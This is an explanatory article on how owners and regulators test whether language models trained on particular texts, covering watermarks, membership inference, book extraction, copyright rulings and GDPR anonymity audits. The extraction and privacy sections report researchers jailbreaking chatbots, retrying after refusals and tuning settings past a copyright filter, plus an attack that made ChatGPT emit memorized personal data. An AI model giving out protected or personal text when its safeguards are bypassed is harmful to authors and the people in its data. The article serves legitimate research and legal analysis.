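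One can test for this preference by counting green words and calculating how likely that count would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues show a short passage with 28 green tokens, where human writing would have about 9. A count that high would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. The researchers consider watermarking a sound method of proof and report that it can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, though, 5% would be 200 billion tokens, more than any newspaper's archive is likely to hold.

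The tiny probabilities also need care, because the usual formulas treat each word as an independent coin toss. *VOW* (2026) notes that detectors can raise more false alarms than theory predicts when text is repetitive. Researchers can measure this directly for a text watermark detector, as *VOW* did on a million ordinary passages. They can't do the same for trained models, because nobody has a million models known to have been trained without a particular newspaper's articles. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) found signs that the formulas can fail for trained models too, and it returns to the ranking test. The owner scores the model with the real key and many other random keys, then reports the real key's rank.

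*STAMP*, another watermarking method, omits this step, which can lead to false accusations. The owner makes several rephrased versions of a dataset, publishes one and keeps the others private. If the model has a lower loss on the published version, the owner concludes that the company trained on it. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tested the method on a model with 1 billion parameters. Each marked dataset made up less than 0.001% of the training text, and STAMP detected more of them than two rival methods did. But the published version may just happen to be easier to predict than the private ones. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, tried STAMP on models that had never trained on the data. On one dataset it gave a false positive 15.8% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

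Huang's group designed a watermark that keeps the exact bound and needs only the model's written answers. They picked 250 pairs of common words at random and had GPT-5 edit 1,000 exam questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. In one question, "animals" became "wildlife" and "activity" became "action by people on the planet". They then asked the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and checked whether the chosen pairs appeared together unusually often. The false positive rate is the share of all possible sets of 250 pairs that would have scored at least as high. This is again a ranking test, but it ranks sets of word pairs instead of strings.

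The test detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% false positive rate, on four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The two rival tests that also needed only written answers succeeded in 36 and 10 runs. When the researchers drew 1,000 random keys for models that had not trained on the data, the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the stated level.

The method was tested only in fine-tuning, the further training that a company gives a finished model, and each model trained on the marked questions three times. When one set of marked questions was mixed with other text, all four models still showed the watermark if the questions made up 3.3% of the tokens, but only the two larger models did at 0.7%. Whether the watermark would survive in the much larger data of a model's main training is unknown. The edits can also change the meaning of the text. Another language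 model judged that between 4% and 7% of the questions no longer meant the same thing, and few novelists would let software rearrange their sentences to provide evidence for a future lawsuit.

### What a likelihood ratio of 73 means

Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, proposes several kinds of marker that readers are unlikely to notice, including rare words, invented phrases and identifiers in code comments. The owner places the markers in sealed escrow and later compares the probabilities the model assigns to them with those it assigns to similar control phrases. Weinberg's main result is a detection rate of 73.4% at a false positive rate of 1%, for a model with 7 billion parameters and an owner who marked 10% of the documents. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 73, well above the 10 that forensic statisticians commonly call strong evidence.

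Weinberg simulated these figures without training a language model, drawing scores at random from bell curves with positions and widths set to match earlier studies. The 1% false positive rate holds because the simulation treats markers and control phrases alike for models that never trained on the markers. A real model might predict a marker more easily than its control even without having trained on it. The ranking test rules this out by choosing the marker at random from the same list as its alternatives, and SIGIL would need to do the same.

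The detection rate looks too high even for the simulation. The average score in this case was 2.35, and a score had to exceed 2.326 to count as a detection at the 1% level, so only about half of the trials should have passed. That would lower the likelihood ratio to about 50.

Even if experiments on real models confirmed the ratio of 73, a court would have to multiply it by the odds based on the other evidence, as with a flag from an ordinary membership test. The ratio alone does not give the odds that the company used the data. If the other evidence puts the probability at 50%, a positive result raises it to almost 99%. If the owner had no particular reason to suspect this company, and the starting probability was 1 in 1,000, a positive result raises it to about 7%.

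A test with a false positive rate of 1% cannot have a likelihood ratio above 100, because the ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, and the detection rate is at most 100%. A newspaper that requires its string to rank first among 10,000 can get much stronger evidence, provided that training on the string would often make it rank first.

### Error control without markers

Most owners have no marker in their text, but some methods are meant to control errors without one. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit the share of works on a list of accused works that are wrongly accused. In the example of the 1,000 articles, that share was more than 40%.

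Their method starts with comparison texts that the company certainly did not use. Each suspect text gets a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of comparison texts that look at least as much like training data as the suspect does:

p = (1 + number of comparison texts with an equal or lower score) / (1 + number of comparison texts)

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, then sets the length of the list of suspects. It sorts the m suspects by p-value from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the permitted share of errors, and puts the first k suspects on the list. Liu and Zeng's group also estimates how many of the suspects the company used, which allows a longer list.

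The guarantee depends on the comparison texts coming from the same distribution as the suspect texts that the company did not use. The group suggests using texts from after the model's cutoff date, but these can again differ from the suspect texts because they mention later events. Suppose the company used none of the publisher's 1,000 articles, but the model predicts older articles better because it has learned about the events in them. If 200 old articles score better than 99% of the new ones, their p-values will be about 0.01. With a permitted error share of 10%, the limit for the 200th article is 200/1,000 × 10%, or 0.02, so all 200 go on the list as false accusations.

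Experiments can miss this failure. One of the group's main benchmarks was the set of Wikipedia pages whose dates and events reveal which ones were used in training. All the pages known to be unused are recent, so the comparison texts match the unused suspects, as they would not in a dispute about old articles. On that benchmark, with a target of 5%, the method kept the share of errors to 4.9% for one model, while a rival method's share reached 13.1%. The mathematics is sound, but the paper acknowledges that the guarantee may fail if the two groups of texts differ substantially, so a publisher would have to show that they don't.

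The method also finds few works when the permitted share of errors is low. With a limit of 10%, it found 1.7% to 5.9% of the members in the Wikipedia benchmark for a model with 20 billion parameters, depending on the score it used. It could find 86% of them only with a limit of 50%, and a publisher can hardly file a list of infringed works if half of them may be wrong.

### A thousand claimants

A false positive rate of 1% may be acceptable when one newspaper tests a model, but it can still lead to false accusations when many owners test the same one. Suppose 1,000 owners each draw a marker and run the ranking test at 1%. If the company used none of their data, about ten of them will still get a positive result. A judge who hears one of those cases will probably not learn about the other 990 or so owners, who found nothing and did not sue.

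How misleading this is depends on how many of the owners have a real complaint. In the table, we assume that the test detects 60% of real cases.

| Owners whose data the company used, out of 1,000 | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 60 | 9 | 13% |

Owners can solve this with a stricter threshold. If each of the 1,000 accuses the company only when its string ranks first among 100,000 candidates, the expected number of false accusations falls from 10 to 0.01. But each owner then needs 100,000 measurements and will miss more cases. To reduce the number of measurements, Wei and colleagues suggest requiring a loss at least four standard deviations below the average for random strings. If the losses follow a bell curve, as they roughly did in their experiments, a loss that low occurs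 by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

The same arithmetic applies to a single owner who runs many tests. A publisher that checks 50 markers on 20 models runs 1,000 tests and should expect about ten false positives at the 1% level. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives a similar result for text watermarks, where the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys the detector tries. A public register of markers and tests, like those for clinical trials, would let a court count the negative results as well as the positive ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would also be better justified for these tests, because the ranking test supplies valid p-values without comparison texts.

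### Old works and cleaned data

Markers cannot help with copies that a company made before the owner added the markers. A newspaper can put a string on its old pages today, but the string will reveal only later visits by a crawler. Markers therefore cannot help with most of the works in the current lawsuits, including the Times articles at issue in 2023.

A marker that the owner planted in time may still never reach the model, even if the company trained on the rest of the text. Software that extracts the readable text from a web page can drop a string hidden in the code, and deduplication can delete a passage that recurs on thousands of pages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of a trap, instead of exact copies, to get past deduplication. Huang's watermark mostly survived when the researchers deleted words, swapped in synonyms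 or inserted emoji at rates of 20% or 30%, but they accept that a company could erase it by rewriting the text thoroughly. Wei's group adds that later fine-tuning might weaken a marker, but nobody had tested this when they wrote.

Tests based on random strings also require access to the model's probabilities, whereas Huang's watermark requires only an ordinary chat interface and several thousand questions.

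## What does it prove when a model reproduces a protected text?

Most authors have never planted a marker, but a passage of their own text can serve as one if a model reproduces it. If a novelist gets a chatbot to reproduce three pages of a novel word for word, that is much better evidence that the model was trained on the novel than a low loss is. A low loss shows only that the model predicts the novel well. That may be because the novel is easy to predict, which would not explain an exact match three pages long.

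A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

Pr(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of the next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a model has never trained on the novel but still has a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, which is generous for fiction. It will get 10 tokens in a row right about once in 1,000 attempts, and 50 in a row about once in a million billion.

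### What makes a match convincing

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the length of a match matters, using the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data anyone can search. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after data collection had ended. They gave the model the 50 tokens before each passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the right tokens.

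| Tokens to reproduce | Success on passages in the training data | Estimated success on other passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the model matched passages it had never trained on about a quarter as often as passages it had trained on. A tester who tried only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. At 50 tokens, the model matched just one of the 2024 passages, and it had in fact trained on that text. Like the later articles in membership tests, the 2024 passages mention newer events, which may make them harder to predict. The true share of coincidences at 10 tokens may therefore be higher than a quarter.

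A longer match is not stronger evidence of training if the text is predictable. A model can continue a list of Roman numerals for pages without having trained on that list. Boilerplate is a different problem because the same text appears in many documents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that many of the memorized documents it found in the training data of a small OLMo 2 model were software licences and similar standard text. A programmer who extracts a licence from a model has shown that the model trained on the licence, but not that it trained on their program, because thousands of other programs include the same licence.

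The match also proves less if the prompt supplies much of the text. In the extreme case, a tester asks the chatbot to repeat a passage. When Cooper and colleagues did this with 3,000 passages from OLMo 2's training data and 3,000 others, the model repeated both kinds equally often. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that will make a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2, it worked just as well on a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals as on a famous one by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's remark, but it could not have memorized Brunson's, because Meta released the model in 2023.

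Cooper argues that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a much-discussed study, makes a subtler version of this mistake. The study fine-tuned three commercial models, gave them plot summaries of passages from 81 books, and collected 100 attempts at each passage. It reported that the models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. But Cooper points out that the study counted any run of five words that appeared anywhere in the book, and that the summaries supplied the names, the events and their order. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a late walk to the marsh, a capable model can write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the sentence.

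For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20–51% even though no single attempt had reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its target passage. Other attempts produced long runs, up to about 460 words, and Cooper accepts those as genuine. The study lacked a negative control, in which the same procedure is run on books published after the model was trained. Without one, nobody can say how much of the 85–90% is coincidence.

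Cooper published the criticism because prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the study in lawsuits. Cooper worked until December 2025 for Microsoft, a defendant in the Times case, and so is not a complete outsider. But anyone can check the objections against the study's published code, and Cooper's other research has done a great deal to show that models memorize books.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

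The best-known test of commercial systems used a much stricter measure. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in August and September 2025 and published after giving the companies 90 days' notice. For each book, they gave the system the first sentence or two and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking it to continue without supplying more of the text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the opening request, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak.

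The researchers then compared the output with the book. Their software found runs of words that appeared in both, in the same order. It joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. Next it joined the remaining blocks across gaps of up to 10 words, and discarded anything shorter than 100. What they call near-verbatim recall is the share of the book that survives:

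recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

For example, if a chatbot writes 60 correct words, gets three wrong and then writes 70 more correct ones, the software joins the two runs and counts 130 words. Neither run would count on its own. The rule misses some real copying, but the matches it does count are unlikely to be coincidental.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

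| System | Jailbreak | Recall | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Most runs on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude produced nearly all of two of them, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, along with two older classics, while none of the systems got past the opening of *The Duchess War*. The researchers had mostly chosen books that another model was known to have memorized, so an author of ordinary fame should expect even less. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

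As a negative control, the group tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four systems had finished training. None of the systems could continue its opening. One book is a small control, but the 100-word minimum already makes false positives unlikely.

Ahmed and colleagues don't treat the table as a ranking, because they adjusted the settings separately for each system, used a jailbreak on only two, and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 also reflects its safeguards, because the system refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. The low score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 had memorized less of the book than the other systems had.

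All four companies have since released newer models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* was published later but tested models of the same generation or older, so its results can't show whether the newest chatbots still reproduce books.

### Memorized but almost impossible to extract

A tester can learn more from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined several of these. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B only a short piece of the opening of the first Harry Potter book, and it reproduced the whole book nearly word for word. But they found that even the largest models had not memorized most books.

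A tester who has downloaded a model can calculate the probability that it will produce a passage, without waiting for the passage to appear. The threshold for a suspicious probability depends on how predictable the book is, so Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama's training data with a book the same author published after the training data ended. They divided each pair of books into overlapping passages of 50 tokens and set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability of any passage in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works.

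The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 38% per token, which would be very high for prose the model had never trained on. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). Only one passage in the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, passed the threshold.

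These percentages have no false positive rate, because each threshold comes from a single newer book, and another book might have contained a more predictable passage. Most of the evidence is far above the thresholds, though. When the group raised each threshold 100,000-fold, the three figures fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

Hardly anyone could get most of this text out of the model by asking for it. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

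1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of success takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, they would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, a tester could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% allowing for small errors. The group proposes reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both improbable without training and obtainable within a realistic number of attempts.

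### Where the text came from

Even a long and surprising match may not show that the company trained on the tester's own copy of a text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages from the training data that the models could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained the models again. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

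This result has a fairly mundane explanation, although it looks like a serious problem for extraction as evidence. The group searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. When they deleted anything that shared five tokens in a row with a passage, only about 1% of the passages survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The models also had to produce only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum. Cooper and colleagues reply that a model with a near-copy in its data has trained on the text in every sense that matters. That is probably right for most copyright owners, for the same reasons as with near-copies in membership tests.

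The experiment weakens a company's denial more than an owner's accusation. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on scrambled copies of a new text. None of the copies shared a long run of tokens with the original, but some of the models could then write out the original. A developer that searches its data only for exact runs could therefore truthfully report finding no match, even though its model can recite the text.

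Quotations are another possible source. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a Hunger Games novel from 2025, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Llama 3.1 came out before the novel, but it gives some of the novel's passages high probabilities because they contain lines from the poem. A careless tester could conclude that Meta had trained the model on the novel. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to search for other places where the passage appears, or extract so much of the book that quotations cannot account for it. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues generally claim only that the systems trained on the recovered passages. They extend the claim to the whole book in just four cases.

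Extraction also doesn't show whether the company bought the book or downloaded it from a pirate library. That difference can be expensive, as when Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies.

A chatbot with web access may reproduce a text it hasn't memorized, because it can fetch a page and copy from it while answering. A tester who wants to prove that a model was trained on the text therefore has to switch web access off first. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, wants the judge in the Times case to treat training and fetching separately. The foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that fetching pages and reproducing them probably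 is not.

Image generators raise the same question about sources. In January 2024 the magazine IEEE Spectrum published tests by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a concept artist for films. Using short prompts, they got the image generator Midjourney to produce pictures almost identical to frames from well-known films. Some prompts that named no film or character still produced recognisable copyrighted characters. A near-copy of a frame, with the same pose, lighting and background, is good evidence that the frame was in the training data, though it may have come from a trailer or a review. A picture of a famous character is weaker evidence that any particular image was in the training data, because the model could have learned the character from thousands of different images.

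### When nothing comes out

A failed extraction is very weak evidence that a company did not use a text. All 5,000 of the earlier Wikipedia passages were in OLMo 2's training data, but the model reproduced only 0.74% of them at 50 tokens. A single attempt of this kind therefore misses more than 99% of the cases in which a text was used. A tester who thinks there is a 50% chance that the company used a passage, tries once and fails should lower that estimate to about 49.8%.

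Trying more passages from the same work helps less than one might hope, because a model may have memorized almost none of it. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, and a calculation covering every passage in the book found almost no trace. (A failed attack is no more conclusive for personal data, where it might reassure people who have reason to worry.)

### Ordinary use or hacking

Even if the Times needed tens of thousands of attempts, as OpenAI objects, luck would not plausibly explain the matches. In the newer books by Llama's authors, the highest probability that any 50-token passage reached was 10⁻²¹. At that probability, 50,000 attempts would have about a 1 in 20 million billion chance of producing one such passage by coincidence. News reports may be more predictable than those books, but the chance would still be very small if this estimate were far too low.

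When judges decide on fair use, they ask whether the copies could replace the original in the market. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the method of extraction may therefore matter as well as the number of attempts. A jailbreak is further from ordinary use than typing the opening words of an article, and fine-tuning is further still. In 2024, Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of Times articles. Cooper explains that fine-tuning can bring out text the model had already memorized, but it also changes the model, so the result does not show what ordinary users would see.

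It isn't always clear whether a test shows that ordinary users could get a protected text from a model. Researchers got most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini without a jailbreak, for less than the price of a paperback. But they had to ask it to continue 171 times, with settings they had adjusted after a copyright filter stopped earlier runs, and few people would read a novel that way.

The judge had not decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use when Rijo reported on the case on 2 November 2026. Both sides were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial. OpenAI had just published excerpts from 20 briefs supporting fair use, including one from the US government. The news organisations had asked the judge in October to reject that defence, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The publishers are suing over 10.8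 million works. The passages in the original complaint can prove that OpenAI's models retained particular articles, but proving the same of millions of others needs different evidence, such as OpenAI's own records.

### Munich and London

German judges have relied on extraction more directly. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, reasoning that the lyrics were too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the output and the memorized text inside the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

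The same court went further in July 2026, in a case against Suno, whose software generates songs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that it ordered the company to pay damages. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the judges found infringement in the training, the model and the outputs. They heard about research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an inexact version of a work. The comparison suits a song that the model produces whenever somebody asks for it. It fits most of Llama's memorized passages less well, because extracting one would take longer than the age of the universe.

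Getty Images lost most of its London case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court held in November 2025 that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its copyright claim about the generator's outputs during the trial, so the judge did not have to decide whether any of them copied particular photographs. Some outputs carried a distorted Getty watermark, which led to a limited finding of trade mark infringement. Such a watermark is strong evidence that the model was trained on Getty's pictures, but it doesn't identify which ones. Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

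In a related case before the European Union's highest court, one of the court's advisers suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court does not have to follow that advice.

### Two American cases without the outputs

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Neither group of authors needed extraction to prove that the company had used their books, but Ahmed and colleagues note that both groups lacked convincing evidence that the models could produce copies of those books for users. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to draw out the text produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books.

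The judge in *Kadrey*, Vince Chhabria, also left an argument open to later plaintiffs. He thought that a flood of AI-generated books could harm the market for human-written ones and so weigh against fair use, but found that these plaintiffs had not shown such harm. Extracting their text from a model would not show it either, because AI-generated books can compete with novels without copying a sentence from them.

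A year after the ruling in *Kadrey*, Llama 3.1 70B was found to have memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Had it come earlier, the result would have strengthened an argument that the model itself contains a copy of the book, as the Munich judges found with song lyrics. It would have been less useful for showing that readers could get the book from Llama, since many of the passages counted in that percentage are too improbable to appear in a user's chat.

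## If privacy attacks fail, does the model hold no personal data?

In data protection, the tester is often the company that trained the model and, unlike most testers in copyright disputes, it hopes the attack will fail. If nobody can get personal data out of the model, the company can argue that the model holds none, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, doesn't apply to it.

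The GDPR covers information about identifiable people and exempts anonymous information. A company whose model falls under the law must have a legal basis for running it, keep it secure, and let people exercise rights such as having their data erased. These duties are much easier to meet for a customer database than for a model with billions of parameters, so companies have good reason to want the exemption.

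### What counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. That December, the EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that some such models may be anonymous, but that regulators have to decide case by case.

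Although a model has no rows of records to look up, the board holds that personal data can remain "absorbed" in its parameters, in a mathematical form from which somebody may be able to recover it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training data directly from the model is insignificant, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant. Both conditions must hold for "any data subject", meaning every person in the training data.

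Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify people, which depend on cost, time and the available technology. They must consider what anybody could do, not just the company, and the European Data Protection Board includes people who were never supposed to get hold of the model. A model that anyone can download may therefore have to withstand stronger attacks than one that only a few employees use. Some models can't qualify as anonymous at all, such as one that a developer fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

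Unlike the novelist, who has to show that a company used the book, a company that claims its model is anonymous has to prove its own claim by showing that the model doesn't reveal anyone's personal data. If the regulator can't confirm from the company's documents that the protective measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

A finding that a model is anonymous can benefit even a company that trained it unlawfully. In the board's view, if the company then makes the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the original breach shouldn't make its use unlawful. If the finding is wrong, the company could keep using a model that still holds personal data the company had no right to use.

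### The French method

CNIL, the French data protection authority, has turned the board's conditions into a procedure. Few people seem to dispute the need for one. When CNIL held a consultation on which threats could allow people to be re-identified from a trained model, every respondent acknowledged privacy risks, according to CNIL (2025).

Under the method in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a company that trained a model on personal data first looks for signs that the model may have memorized some of it. These signs include names, faces or exact birth dates in the data, duplicated records, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data. Rare records deserve particular attention because models tend to memorize them first. One sign can be enough to make attack tests necessary, and tests may still be needed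 if the company finds none.

CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts who will develop lung cancer from air pollution. Its training data includes patients' locations, medical histories and habits, but only a few patients come from certain areas. An attacker could use the model's scores for those patients to work out whether they have the disease. CNIL considers these rare records enough reason to test the model.

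The company then attacks its own model, starting with the easiest methods. In another example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports in which it has replaced the patients' names. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. This doesn't prove that the reports are safe. The hospital can stop there if it assumes that the medical data is just as easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the patients are.

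A company whose model isn't anonymous can instead enclose it in a system that limits access and filters the output. Using that system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model inside it does not. CNIL requires attack tests in every such case, and users must have no reasonable way of accessing the model directly.

Companies also have to repeat the analysis as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the company may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL can order it to retrain or withdraw the model. The company may escape liability if it tested properly and the new attack was unforeseeable. That seems fair to the company, but it also means that a model can turn out not to have been anonymous even though nobody broke the rules.

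### PANAME

Few companies have the expertise to run these attacks well. Researchers have published many of them, mostly as experimental code for scientific papers, and there is no common standard for running them. On 26 June 2025, CNIL and its partners launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a shared software library. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), CNIL runs the project and supplies the legal framework, while PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital platforms, writes most of the software. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks on computer systems, and IPoP, a privacy research project, provides the scientific direction.

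In March 2026 the partners were looking for companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the library. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) offered volunteers early use of the tests and a workshop on 13 April, but no payment. CNIL asked applicants whether they could supply the reference models that stronger membership tests need, and what might prevent them, such as a lack of computing power. It also warned that an attack can itself count as processing personal data. Volunteers had to keep the tests secure and could not base decisions about individuals on the results.

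The first version of PANAME came out on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). About thirty companies had tried it by then, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library covers the whole test, from connecting to the model to writing the report, with either black-box or white-box access. It includes membership inference and the related attacks of attribute inference and reconstruction. Attribute inference uses a model to fill in a missing fact about someone, such as their income, and reconstruction produces an approximation of a training example, such as a face.

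A company testing its own model with PANAME has advantages the novelist lacks. It knows whose records it used, so it can measure the false positive rate on similar people whose records it left out. It can also inspect the model's parameters and train reference models if it can afford to. But it has no incentive to look for the strongest attack, because a weak one is cheaper and more likely to produce the result the company wants.

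### Why a failed attack proves so little

The partners warn that a negative result can't rule out leakage. The EDPB likewise accepts a passed test only as evidence that the model resists the attacks the company tried.

A model can hold personal data even if privacy attacks fail to extract it, as ChatGPT showed in 2023. Standard extraction methods recovered very little of its training data because OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations instead of continuing a text. Then Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), found a type of request that made it stop conversing and output what it had memorized. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages, some of which contained people's contact details. An attack at that price is surely among the "means reasonably likely to be used", yet a company that had tested ChatGPT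 a few months earlier could have reported in good faith that very little training data could be extracted.

Even with a fixed attack, a failure may only mean that the company tested the wrong people. Suppose it trained a model on the records of 10 million people, attacked a random 1,000 of them and extracted nothing. It can then say with 95% confidence that the attack works on fewer than 0.3% of the people in the data, because a higher share would probably have produced at least one success. That could still be almost 30,000 people. CNIL emphasizes rare records, and a company that starts with the most unusual people is more likely to find the exposed ones.

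### Fifty people in 10,000

A single average can hide the people whom a membership test exposes, as it did with Carlini's imaginary Attack A. Suppose that a company tries an attack on 10,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. The attack identifies 50 of those 5,000 with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its accuracy is:

(50 + 9,950 × 0.5) / 10,000 = 50.25%

Tossing a coin for each of the 10,000 people would beat that accuracy about 31% of the time. The AUC is 0.505, which is also close to the 0.5 expected from chance. A company could honestly report that the attack did no better than chance, even though 50 people had lost their privacy completely.

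These people show up if the company measures the attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly flags 5 of the 5,000 people who weren't in the data. It correctly flags the 50 exposed people and about 5 others by luck, which gives a true positive rate of 1.1%. That rate is low, but it is eleven times what guessing would achieve, and about 55 of the 60 people flagged were in the data.

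This measure can still miss one exposed person. If the attack could detect only one of the 5,000 with certainty, it would flag about 6 members at that threshold instead of 5, a difference too small to notice. The EDPB's condition applies to that one person too, so a company has to find the people most at risk and report their results separately.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five published defences for image classifiers and found that earlier tests had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Those tests used membership attacks, often ones that a defence could easily confuse, and mostly reported results for a whole dataset. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr adapted the attacks to each defence and measured how well they worked on the most vulnerable examples. To imitate these, they planted examples such as pictures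 with wrong labels, which a model can hardly learn except by memorizing them.

Results for deliberately mislabelled pictures may be a poor estimate of how many people are at risk, because people's medical records may not be as odd as those pictures. The results are more useful for challenging a company's claim that nobody is at risk, since real datasets also contain strange records and mistakes.

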